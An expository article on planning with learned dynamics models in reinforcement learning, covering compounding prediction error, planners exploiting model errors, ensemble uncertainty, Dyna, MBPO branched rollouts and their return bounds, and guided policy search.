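# Planning with a Learned Dynamics Model: Staying Close to the Data or Propagating Uncertainty

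## Why plans fail where a learned model has little data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of the environment, and often the reward, from the current state and the chosen action. The agent can then try out behaviour in the model before it acts, so it may need fewer interactions with the environment. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that methods without a model often need millions or billions of these interactions.

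Planning with a learned model adds a source of failure, because the model is learned from limited data and its predictions are guesses where that data is sparse. A plan that passes through such a region can look excellent in the model and fail in reality. Researchers have two main remedies. Data-close planning keeps plans near the states and behaviour in the data. Uncertainty propagation estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and carries that uncertainty from each predicted step to the next.

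### States, rewards and the learning loop

The cart-pole, a standard test problem, illustrates these terms. A cart runs along a track with a pendulum hanging freely from it. A controller pushes the cart left or right to swing the pendulum up and balance it upright in the middle of the track. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) uses a simulated version in which the force can reach 10 newtons in either direction. The controller picks a new force every tenth of a second and looks 2.5 seconds ahead, so the horizon is 25 steps.

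The state here is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The action is the force. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, close to zero while the pendulum's tip is below the horizontal and rising to one as the tip approaches its target. (Deisenroth and colleagues minimise a cost, which is one minus this reward.) What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return,

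r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 100, is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead the agent cares.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π from then on. Value differs from reward: a pendulum swinging fast through its lowest point earns almost nothing at that instant, but its value may be high because the next swing could carry it to the top. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, build most of their algorithms on the recursive property of values known as the Bellman equation,

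V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

in which s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the policy's choices and the environment's randomness. The equation permits a shortcut called bootstrapping. An agent that has predicted H steps ahead can stop there, put its current value estimate γ^H V(s_H) in place of all the later rewards, and avoid looking further. It then depends less on the dynamics model and more on the value estimate, which may itself be wrong.

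The agent first applies random forces to the cart and records the state, action and next state of each transition. It fits a dynamics model to this record, typically by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed changes of state. It then plans with the model, applies the plan to the real cart, adds the new transitions to the record, refits the model and repeats. Deisenroth and colleagues' PILCO method learned to control a physical cart-pole in this way from 17.5 seconds of experience.

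Planning takes two forms. In model predictive control, the agent proposes many action sequences and predicts the outcome of each with a rollout, a chain of predicted states made by feeding the model's outputs back into it. It executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. In the second form, the agent uses rollouts to train a policy, which then acts without search. In both forms, an optimiser compares predicted returns, so errors in the predictions affect the actions the agent takes.

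The first model is trained on random pushes, which almost never bring the pendulum near the upright position, so it has no data from the region the pendulum must reach. Deisenroth and colleagues observe that a long prediction then leaves the range of the data and becomes essentially arbitrary, while a model that outputs a single number gives no sign that this has happened.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how an ensemble estimates one of them

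A model's prediction of the next state can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is randomness in the environment, called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, gusts of air or a slipping wheel can make the same push from the same state end differently each time. No amount of data removes this uncertainty. The second is having too little data to predict what happens, called epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent collects more. In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) stress that epistemic uncertainty matters even when the environment is deterministic. The simulated pendulum could follow exact laws, and the agent would still be unable to predict how it moves near the top.

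A planner has to accept aleatoric uncertainty because it is part of the task. Where epistemic uncertainty is high, the model's prediction may be wrong, and the agent can either avoid the region or go there to collect data.

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty with neural networks is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Let member i predict the next state as a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². As *Biased Dreams* (2026) explains, the members' variances represent aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty. The variance of the pooled prediction is the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of the σᵢ², and an epistemic part, the variance of the μᵢ.

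If five members of an ensemble predict that a push will leave the pendulum turning at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 radians per second, their standard deviation is about 0.06, and the data were evidently sufficient to determine the prediction. If they predict −1, 0, 2, 3 and 6, the average is still 2.0 but the standard deviation is about 2.4. A planner that used only the average would treat the two cases alike.

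The method assumes that the ensemble's members will disagree where there are little data, because training forces them to agree only where data exist. But the members share an architecture and a training set, so they can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports evidence that ensembles can be unreliable far from the data. For five models trained from different random seeds, disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the true prediction error in situations produced by the task's own policy. In situations produced by random behaviour, the correlation was 0.027, too low to be useful.

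Ensemble disagreement also looks more trustworthy for ranking predictions by error than for estimating how large the errors are. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the five-member ensemble of a published dynamics model for a four-legged robot. At a hundred steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But if the disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of the true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, and only 4.6% did. This is partly because the software feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, which keeps their differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The study covers one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so it doesn't show how much the miscalibration would harm a planner.

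### How errors compound

Model errors do harm even without a planner. In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a mistake at step one shifts every later prediction.

How fast the damage grows depends on two quantities. Let e be the largest error the model makes in a single step. Let L be the sensitivity of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant). The real system and the rollout start from the same state and receive the same actions. After one step they are at most e apart. In the second step the dynamics stretch that gap to at most Le, and the model adds a fresh error of at most e. In general,

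error after k + 1 steps ≤ L × (error after k steps) + e,

and adding up the terms over H steps gives

error after H steps ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply He when L = 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the sum for random as well as deterministic dynamics, measuring the gap between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. Their proof works with the sensitivity of the true dynamics or with that of the learned model, whichever is smaller. They also showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear systems, so no better general formula exists without further assumptions.

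The table gives the bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Sensitivity L | 5 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

The sensitivity has little effect on the error bound over five steps but largely determines it over fifty. If the state variables range over roughly one unit, an error bound of 11.6 is too large to guarantee anything about the prediction, even though the model is accurate to one part in a hundred at each step.

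Which row applies depends on the system, and often on its current state. When a pendulum hangs down with some friction, small disturbances die out. Near the upright position, a slight lean grows into a fall, so L is above 1 in the region the cart-pole task requires. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that values above 1 are the norm for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects, where making or missing a contact changes what follows. It proposes predicting the state many steps ahead in one jump. This avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but the function becomes harder to learn as the jump gets longer.

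The formula gives a worst case, and measured errors do not always follow it. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four learned models on simple physical scenes and found that error grew exponentially in one, which predicts each state from the last one only. The error of the other three changed much less with the horizon. In one task it fell, probably because the spinning object came to rest and became easy to predict. How a model is trained also matters. Singh compared two versions of the quadruped model, one trained only to predict the next step from recorded states and one trained on its own rollouts. On two withheld recordings, over 368 steps, the first had a normalised error of 3.8 and the second 0.54. Always predicting the average state would have scored 0.94, better than the first version. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews ways to reduce compounding error and concludes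 that none eliminates it.

The bound requires the one-step error to stay below e at every state and action the rollouts visit, a condition that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states explicitly. This assumption matters more for planning than the points above, because an engineer who measures e on held-out recordings has measured it only near the data. A rollout that drifts away from the data meets larger one-step errors, which push it further away. The figures in the table are therefore too optimistic for any plan that leaves the region near the data, and the model's predictions may become unreliable well before fifty steps.

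### How planning exploits errors

Compounding errors would affect even a randomly chosen sequence of actions. Planning adds a second problem because the planner compares many candidate sequences and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. That prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its return.

Suppose that 200 candidate plans are equally good, and that the model's errors in predicting their value are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Although the model is unbiased, the plan with the highest prediction will on average look about 2.7σ better than it is, because choosing the highest prediction favors plans with large positive errors. Errors are largest where data are scarce, so the selected plan is also more likely to come from those regions. Researchers call this model exploitation.

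Lutter and colleagues recorded 500 episodes on each of five simulated control tasks, trained dynamics models on the recordings, and compared planning in those models with planning in the simulator itself. The planner rarely overestimated the reward it was about to obtain when it used the simulator, but frequently did when it used the learned models. In the hardest task, which involves a humanoid body, it overestimated the reward at almost every step, and the plans had the humanoid floating in mid-air. In another task, where the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, the planner tried to move the ball straight through the cup's wall.

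In the ball-and-cup task, the model predicted the bounce correctly when Lutter and colleagues replayed ordinary sequences of actions. Only the search found a sequence for which the model predicted no bounce, so the planner was exploiting a specific error, not just working with an inaccurate model. This may explain why average prediction error was a poor guide to how well a model worked for planning, since an average over recorded behaviour is weak evidence of accuracy in the few places where a planner will end up. Training the models on longer rollouts kept reducing the error, but on some tasks the reward started to fall. Ensembles roughly doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task for one type of model, but Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent exploitation.

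*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that careful modelling largely cannot eliminate the problem in environments with finitely many states and actions. It defines a learned model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their true ranking. Suppose a model's ordering of policies differs at all from the true ordering, and the model does not rate all policies equal. The paper proves that every open set of policies, meaning any set that includes all small variations of some policy, then contains such a reversed pair. Considering only nearly optimal policies therefore does not prevent reversals.

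The theorem says nothing about how large the reversals are, and small ones may be harmless. For these the same work derives a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No pair of policies can then be reversed by more than ε in both rankings as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) does not exceed

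H(ε, δ) = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For δ = 0.01 and a tolerated reversal of ε = 1, this allows an effective horizon of 11 steps. Because δ is taken over all states and actions, a single unvisited state where the model is badly wrong can push it close to 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to 1 + ε, barely more than planning one step ahead. With limited data, such a guarantee is useful only if the agent can keep its plans out of regions the data does not cover.

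Exploitation is not always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It gives two likely reasons: the prediction horizon is short, and the agent replans at every step, which corrects its course before an error can grow. This fits both the compounding bound and the safe horizon, but the result comes from one task, and a short horizon is a drawback when the reward lies far away.

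### Two remedies and a claim about the learning signal

Moerland and colleagues divide responses to an uncertain model into two groups, which they call data-close planning and uncertainty propagation. Data-close planning keeps the planner near regions the agent has observed. Their examples are Dyna, which starts from visited states and predicts a single step, and Guided Policy Search, which constrains each new plan to resemble the policy that gathered the data. Uncertainty propagation estimates the model's uncertainty and carries it through the rollout, either with formulas, as PILCO does, or with a set of sampled states called particles.

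The division between staying close to the data and propagating uncertainty is useful but not sharp. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, groups ensembles, short rollouts and penalties on uncertain states together as methods that keep the agent where its model is reliable. According to the paper, all of these methods give up any improvement that lies beyond the model's coverage. For a cart-pole agent whose data come from random pushes, that could mean never swinging the pole upright. A planner can use an uncertainty estimate either to account for what might happen far from the data or to avoid going there.

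Moerland and colleagues make the stronger claim that propagating uncertainty allows robust planning over long horizons. They write that as a rollout departs from the data, model uncertainty increases, predictions spread out over the state space, and "the learning signal will naturally vanish". The learning signal is the gradient, or the difference in predicted return, that the planner uses to improve a plan. If the predicted cart-pole pendulum could be at any angle with equal probability after 25 steps, the expected reward at that step is the same whatever the controller did, so the step does not affect the choice of action. The planner would therefore ignore the parts of the future that the model cannot predict, without anyone having to limit the planning horizon.

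This would be a convenient safety mechanism, but the survey contains no derivation or measurement to support it, so it should be treated as a hypothesis. It works only if the estimated uncertainty grows with the error, which did not happen in the quadruped model that Singh examined. It also requires a wide spread of predictions to flatten the expected reward, which depends on the shape of the reward function.

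The best-known cart-pole experiment links the vanishing signal to the opposite cause, ignoring uncertainty about the dynamics. Deisenroth and colleagues compared their usual model with a version that kept only its best guess of the dynamics and discarded the uncertainty. Learning succeeded in 94.52% of cases with the usual model and in none with the other version. They attribute the failure to the second model predicting arbitrary trajectories far from the target, "resulting in vanishing policy gradients".

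## Starting short model rollouts from visited states

An agent can keep its predictions near the data by starting them from states it has visited. It predicts one or a few steps ahead and learns from the result, so errors have little time to compound. Richard Sutton proposed this in 1990 in an architecture called Dyna, and many later methods are variations on it.

### The Dyna loop

The original version, Dyna-Q, learns an action value Q(s, a) for every state and action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then always chooses the highest-valued action. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop as follows.

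1. Act. The agent observes state s, chooses action a with its current policy, and receives a reward r and a next state s′.
2. Update the value. It moves Q(s, a) towards what it has just experienced, Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum is over the next action a′ and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.
3. Update the model. In a small deterministic environment the model can be a table that records r and s′ for each pair (s, a).
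4. Plan. The agent picks a state it has visited before and an action, predicts the reward and next state with the model, and applies the update from step 2 to the prediction. It does this N times and then acts again.

Without steps 3 and 4 this is Q-learning, a standard method that uses no model. Suppose an agent travels a corridor of ten cells with a reward at the far end. A Q-learning agent learns on its first trip only that the last cell is valuable, on its second that the one before it is, and so on, so it needs ten trips to carry the information back to the start. A Dyna agent can do this after one trip, because its model already links the cells. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) compared the two methods on a maze. Q-learning needed 531,000 steps of experience to reach an optimal policy and Dyna needed 62,000, though Dyna did about six times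 as much computation.

### Visited states, untried actions

Moerland and colleagues list Dyna under data-close planning. That label fits the states where predictions start, but it may not fit what follows, because step 4 doesn't specify how the agent picks the action. In Aminmansour and colleagues' pseudocode for the original algorithm, the agent picks an action it has already taken in that state. In their general description, and in most later versions, the current policy picks the action.

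Suppose the cart-pole agent once visited a state where the pendulum leaned slightly to the right, and responded with a gentle push. Its policy has since changed and now applies the full 10 newtons in that state. The state is in the data, but its combination with this action is not, so the model has to extrapolate. If the rollout continues, the next state may also be outside the data, and the policy's next action is again not restricted to actions in the data. Starting short rollouts from visited states limits how long a rollout can stay away from the data, but not how far any single action can depart from it.

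Restricting the agent to actions it has tried would remove this risk, but it would also remove most of the reason for learning a model. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) compares models with experience replay, which stores real transitions and learns from them repeatedly. If a model matches the recorded transitions perfectly and the agent queries it only at those points, the updates are the same as in replay. An imperfect model queried at the same points should do no better. A model can therefore improve on replay only by generalising beyond the recorded transitions, where its predictions may be wrong.

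### How much a single predicted step adds

In *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018) measured the benefit of one-step predictions on six Atari games. To rule out model error, they first gave the agent a perfect copy of the game emulator as its model. After every real step, the agent drew 100 states from its 10,000 most recent ones and simulated one step from each with its current policy. They compared this agent with one that had no model but made equally many updates on its real experience. In every game except Seaquest, the perfect model offered little advantage over the extra updates.

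They then kept the total at 100 simulated steps per real step and varied the rollout length: 33 rollouts of 3 steps, 10 of 10, 2 of 50, or one of 100. One-step rollouts did worst in all six games. With longer rollouts, the agent came close to the performance of a model-free agent with a hundred times as much real experience.

Holland and colleagues conclude that a model must generate unfamiliar experience to be worth using. One step from a familiar state usually leads to a state much like those the agent has already stored, while a long rollout with a new policy can reach less familiar ones. This is a problem for planning that stays close to the data, because the most useful predictions lie far from the data, where a learned model is least reliable. When Holland and colleagues replaced the emulator with a neural network trained on expert play, medium-length rollouts worked best in most games,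 and performance in Asterix peaked at ten steps. Planning did especially badly in Space Invaders because the network predicted bullets poorly. When the agent learned its model during play, planning consistently beat the extra updates in three of the six games.

Replay is also a stronger baseline than early comparisons suggested. In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, which trains its policy only on data from a learned model and needs about two hours of play per Atari game. They found it more data-efficient than Rainbow DQN, a replay-based method whose usual settings assume 50 million interactions. van Hasselt and colleagues reran Rainbow with settings for scarce data, using more updates per interaction, returns that sum rewards over 20 steps instead of 3, and an earlier start to replay. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions, was about 25% ahead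 after 100,000, and scored higher in 17 of 26 games. It replayed 3.2 million transitions, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million. The two systems also differ in ways other than the use of a model, so the experiment cannot isolate the model's contribution. But it suggests that Rainbow's poor tuning contributed a good deal to the earlier result.

### Branched rollouts in MBPO

The best-known modern descendant of Dyna is model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, developed on simulated robots. It uses branched rollouts. Each starts from a stored real state and follows the current policy for k steps in the model, so a Dyna prediction is a branched rollout with k = 1. The algorithm repeats these steps:

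1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the real transitions so far. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
3. Draw 400 stored states at random and run a k-step rollout from each, using a randomly chosen member of the ensemble for every prediction. Store the predicted transitions in a separate dataset.
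4. Update the policy between 20 and 40 times on the model's data, then return to step 2. After 1,000 real steps, which make up one epoch, return to step 1.

The updates in step 4 use Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free method that trains a policy (the actor) and a network that estimates action values (the critic). The rollout predictions come from different members of the ensemble, so disagreement between members adds variety to the rollouts. MBPO does not use this disagreement to penalise rollouts or end them early.

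Janner and colleagues fixed the rollout length for each task in advance. It stayed at one step for the half-cheetah, the inverted pendulum and the two-legged walker. For the one-legged hopper, it rose linearly from 1 to 15 between epochs 20 and 100, so it was 8 at epoch 60, after 60,000 real steps. It rose from 1 to 25 for the four-legged ant over the same epochs, and for the humanoid between epochs 20 and 300. These increases are based on the assumption that the model improves with data, and the schedule does not change if the model fails to improve. Later methods set the length according to the model's uncertainty.

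On these tasks, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model and reached similar final performance. On the ant task, it performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. The hopper and walker tasks took the equivalent of 14 and 40 minutes of real-time experience.

In further tests on the hopper task, SAC with the same number of updates but no model learned only slightly faster than ordinary SAC, so the model's data made a difference. Keeping k at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also found that predicted and real returns of a trained hopper policy were highly correlated, with no sign that the policy exploited the model. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return.

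One-step predictions helped a simulated hopper a great deal and Atari agents very little, although both experiments controlled for the number of updates. The difference in available actions may explain part of this. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and a single one often changes little on the screen. A robot's joints accept a continuous range of forces, so the action that the current policy chooses in a stored state is almost always one the agent has never tried there. If this is right, MBPO benefits from one-step rollouts because they predict the result of a new action in a state the agent has already visited.

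### What the return bounds imply about rollout length

Janner and colleagues also tried to justify short rollouts mathematically. They first considered rollouts that run entirely in the model, for which the guaranteed gap between predicted and true return grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). They then derived two bounds for branched rollouts. Both use the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. The terms are:

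- η[π], the true return of the current policy π.
- η_branch[π], the return in the branched scheme, where the older policy that gathered the data acts in the real environment up to the branching point and π then acts in the model for k steps.
- r_max, the largest reward in absolute value.
- ε_π, the largest distance in any state between the action probabilities of π and those of the data-gathering policy.
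- ε_m, the average distance between true and predicted transitions on the states that the data-gathering policy visits, taken at the time step where this average is largest.
- ε_m′, the same model error on the states that π visits.

Theorem 4.2 uses the error on the old policy's states:

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)].

Theorem 4.3 uses the error on the current policy's states:

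η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m′/(1 − γ)].

The terms that contain γ^k come from starting rollouts in states that an older policy reached. They shrink as k grows because the current policy then determines more of the trajectory. The term proportional to k comes from relying on the model.

To find the best k in Theorem 4.3, note that the first two terms in the bracket add up to γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)². Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the penalty by 2r_max γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises it by 2r_max ε_m′/(1 − γ). Another step is therefore worthwhile as long as

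γ^k ε_π > ε_m′.

The best length is the first k at which this fails, which is ln(ε_π/ε_m′)/ln(1/γ) rounded up, or zero if ε_m′ is at least as large as ε_π. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the penalty at k = 0 is 2,000 r_max, and the best lengths are these:

| Model error ε_m′ | Best rollout length k | Penalty at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 2,000 r_max |
| 0.09 | 11 | 1,989 r_max |
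| 0.05 | 69 | 1,690 r_max |
| 0.01 | 230 | 658 r_max |

In Theorem 4.2 an additional step takes the same amount off the error bound but adds 2r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The reduction is 2r_max γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ), which is always smaller than the increase, so the bound is tightest at k = 0, where the model isn't used. For ε_m = 0.05 the first step removes 20 r_max and adds 50 r_max. In Theorem 4.3, with ε_m′ = 0.05, the same step adds only 10 r_max. The increase is larger in Theorem 4.2 because that theorem doesn't include a measure of the model's error on the new policy's states and uses a worst-case bound instead.

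Janner and colleagues replaced this assumption with a measurement. They trained models on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the models, and recorded the models' error as the policy changed. The error rose with the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the policies, but it rose more slowly for models with more training data. They approximated the error as ε_m′ ≈ ε_m + cε_π, where c is the measured slope. By the condition above, using the model is then worthwhile if ε_m + cε_π < ε_π, which requires the model to be accurate on its training data and its error to grow more slowly than the policy changes.

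The penalties in the table are too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max and γ is 0.99, no two returns can differ by more than 200 r_max, but the smallest penalty in the table is 658 r_max. The theorem's best rollout lengths, 69 and 230 steps, are also well above the 1 to 25 steps that worked in practice. The theorem makes the trade-off explicit, but it helps little in choosing k.

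Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more basic problem. The bounds cover random transitions, but the simulated robots in the experiments move deterministically. If the model also predicts a single next state, any mistake, however small, makes the total variation distance 1. The distance is also 1 for a Gaussian prediction, which gives zero probability to any exact state. With ε_m′ = 1, the best choice even under Theorem 4.3 is k = 0. Fan and Ramadge instead measure how far the predicted state is from the true one, and they prove that branching reduces the error in the return for both random and deterministic transitions.

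They also object that Theorem 4.3 favours long rollouts when the model is almost perfect, even though errors accumulate with length. This objection seems less damaging, because a perfect model has no errors to accumulate, and Holland and colleagues got better results from long rollouts in a perfect emulator. In *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis of branching to agents that learn across many related tasks, and again found that branched rollouts can have a tighter guarantee than rollouts run entirely in the model.

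### Misleading values at the end of a rollout

A short rollout avoids compounding errors by bootstrapping early, so a one-step Dyna update relies heavily on the estimated value of the predicted next state. If the model predicts a state that the agent rarely visits, or one that cannot exist, real experience has done little or nothing to correct that estimate. Aminmansour and colleagues call such values hallucinated. They propose that planning does harm when it moves the values of real states towards those of simulated states.

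Their test environment, BorderWorld, is a 42-by-42 grid with a reward of 1 at a central goal and a border that the agent cannot enter. They gave the agents a model that was perfect except that it allowed moves into the border, and they set all initial values to 1. The border cells therefore looked as good as the goal. Planning copied this high value to the real cells nearby, and the agents kept trying to walk into the border. Real experience could not correct the border values directly, because no agent could reach those cells.

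The experiment compared models that predict forwards with models that predict backwards, from a state to one that might have preceded it. With a backward model, the agent can start from a real state, predict a predecessor, and update the predecessor's value towards the real state's. A model error then mostly affects the value of a state that may not exist. Over 250,000 steps and 30 runs, the two variants that updated only towards real states learned the task, while the three that updated towards simulated states soon stopped improving.

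BorderWorld was built to produce this failure, so the results on ordinary tasks with learned models matter more. In two simple games, Catcher and Puddleworld, three of the four main variants updated towards simulated states and did worse than Q-learning without planning. The fourth, which predicts several steps backwards, did best. The pattern was weaker on a cart-pole balancing task, where every variant except the multi-step forward one beat Q-learning. Continuing to train the models during learning changed some rankings but not the general trend. Backward models have the added problem that the likely previous state depends on the policy, which Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided by training them on data from a fixed policy.

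Bootstrapping can also make the values grow without limit. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a common value-learning rule with linear value estimates is stable when it uses stored transitions sampled uniformly, but can diverge when a model generates the next states. An extreme case of their two-state example shows how. Let the estimated value of state 1 be w and that of state 2 be 2w, and let all rewards be zero, so the correct w is 0. Suppose the agent updates only state 1, and the model predicts that state 2 follows. Each update changes w to

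w + α(γ × 2w − w) = w(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and is more than a hundred times larger after 50 updates. Updating state 2 as well could stop the growth, but state 2 is not among the sampled states. Because the states the agent updates differ from the states the model leads to, values can diverge even with a perfect model. Van Hasselt and colleagues caution that divergence need not happen in practice, and SimPLe was stable enough to learn. The risk from uncorrected values is greater when the agent has only a fixed dataset to learn from.

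### Failures on the DeepMind Control tasks

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) reproduced its success there with one-step rollouts, then tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and uses the same physics engine. With the same settings, MBPO never improved on a random policy in six of 15 tasks. SAC, which is MBPO without the model's data, learned all six. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that synthetic data hurt in all 15 tasks, but in their own results MBPO matched SAC on some of them. Aligned Latent Models, a method from the same family with a different learner, failed on the same six tasks.

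Starting rollouts from visited states gives little protection against model error if the model is inaccurate even at those states, as the learned models often were. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured prediction error on transitions from the training data, as a percentage of the size of the true next observation and reward. The error settled well below 25% in the Gym tasks, but above 100% in the failing hopper tasks and above 25% in the other failing tasks.

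By default, 95% of each training batch was synthetic. Raising the synthetic share lowered the final return on both tasks tested, and on one of them, which requires a humanoid to stand up, even a small share severely hurt performance. On several tasks, the critic greatly underestimated returns or predicted none at all, but on the four-legged tasks it overestimated them more than SAC's critic did. None of the 174 hyperparameter settings tried, over 441 runs, solved the problem.

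They also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself on six tasks, including both earlier failures and earlier successes. The agent could now learn where it had failed before, but on four of the six tasks it still did not consistently beat SAC. Model error is therefore only part of the explanation. This fits the Atari experiments, in which one-step rollouts in a perfect emulator gave little benefit beyond that of extra updates on real data.

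Another possible cause is that networks lose the ability to learn after too many updates. MBPO makes 20 per real step, while SAC makes one. Periodically resetting the actor and critic let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on the two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets outperformed the reset MBPO on most tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil called the performance gap between the two task collections fundamental and said they could not close it. They did not extend this conclusion to every Dyna-style method, and noted that DreamerV3, which plans in a learned compressed representation, performs very well on the DeepMind tasks.

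A year later, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley, 2025) traced much of the failure to two design choices. First, MBPO's networks predict the next state and the reward together, although the two can have very different scales. The larger state targets then dominate training, so the model learns the reward poorly and the critic underestimates returns. Second, the networks predict the next state as a change from the current one, which on these tasks inflates the variance of the predictions and makes the synthetic transitions unreliable.

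Barkley repairs MBPO with two small changes, normalising the state and reward targets separately and having the networks predict the next state directly. The repaired MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed, which suggests its gap with SAC was less fundamental than it had seemed. Variants of MBPO that use the model's uncertainty to filter, penalise or reject synthetic transitions had the same failures until they received the same repair.

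## Limiting how far a new policy moves from the one that gathered the data

Even when rollouts start from visited states, the policy can choose actions that the agent has never tried there. Another way to stay close to the data is to restrict the policy itself. The agent gathers data with one policy, fits a model, and accepts a new policy only if it behaves much like the old one, because the model was trained on little data from any other behaviour. MBPO's bounds on return include a penalty for this change of policy, but the algorithm does not limit the change.

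Guided policy search limits how far a new policy moves from the one that gathered the data. Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, developed a version for robots with unknown dynamics. Its dynamics model is too inaccurate for ordinary planning, and the method works only because each new controller stays close to the last.

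### A local model and a limited step

The method begins with a simple controller for one task and one starting position. At each time step t, the controller draws its action a_t from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends linearly on the state s_t:

a_t ~ N(K_t s_t + k_t, C_t).

The matrix K_t determines how strongly the controller corrects deviations, and k_t is the fixed part of the action. The covariance C_t adds random variation, which provides data on slightly different actions. The method repeats four steps:

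1. Run the current controller on the robot for 5 to 20 trials.
2. For every time step, fit a linear model with Gaussian noise that predicts s_{t+1} from s_t and a_t.
3. Among the controllers whose trajectories stay within a KL divergence of ε from those of the current controller, find the one with the lowest expected cost under this model.
4. Make it the current controller and return to step 1.

Let c(s, a) be the cost of one time step and τ a whole trajectory, and let p̂ and p be the distributions of trajectories under the old and new controllers. Step 3 is then the problem

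minimise E_p[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] subject to KL(p(τ) ‖ p̂(τ)) ≤ ε.

A linear model of a robot arm is accurate only near the recorded trajectories. According to Levine and Abbeel, an optimiser with no limit on policy change can return a controller arbitrarily different from the old one, and large changes soon lead to unstable states that score poorly and from which the method does not recover. When the true dynamics are known, an optimiser can guard against this by testing several step sizes, but on a real robot each test would need new trials.

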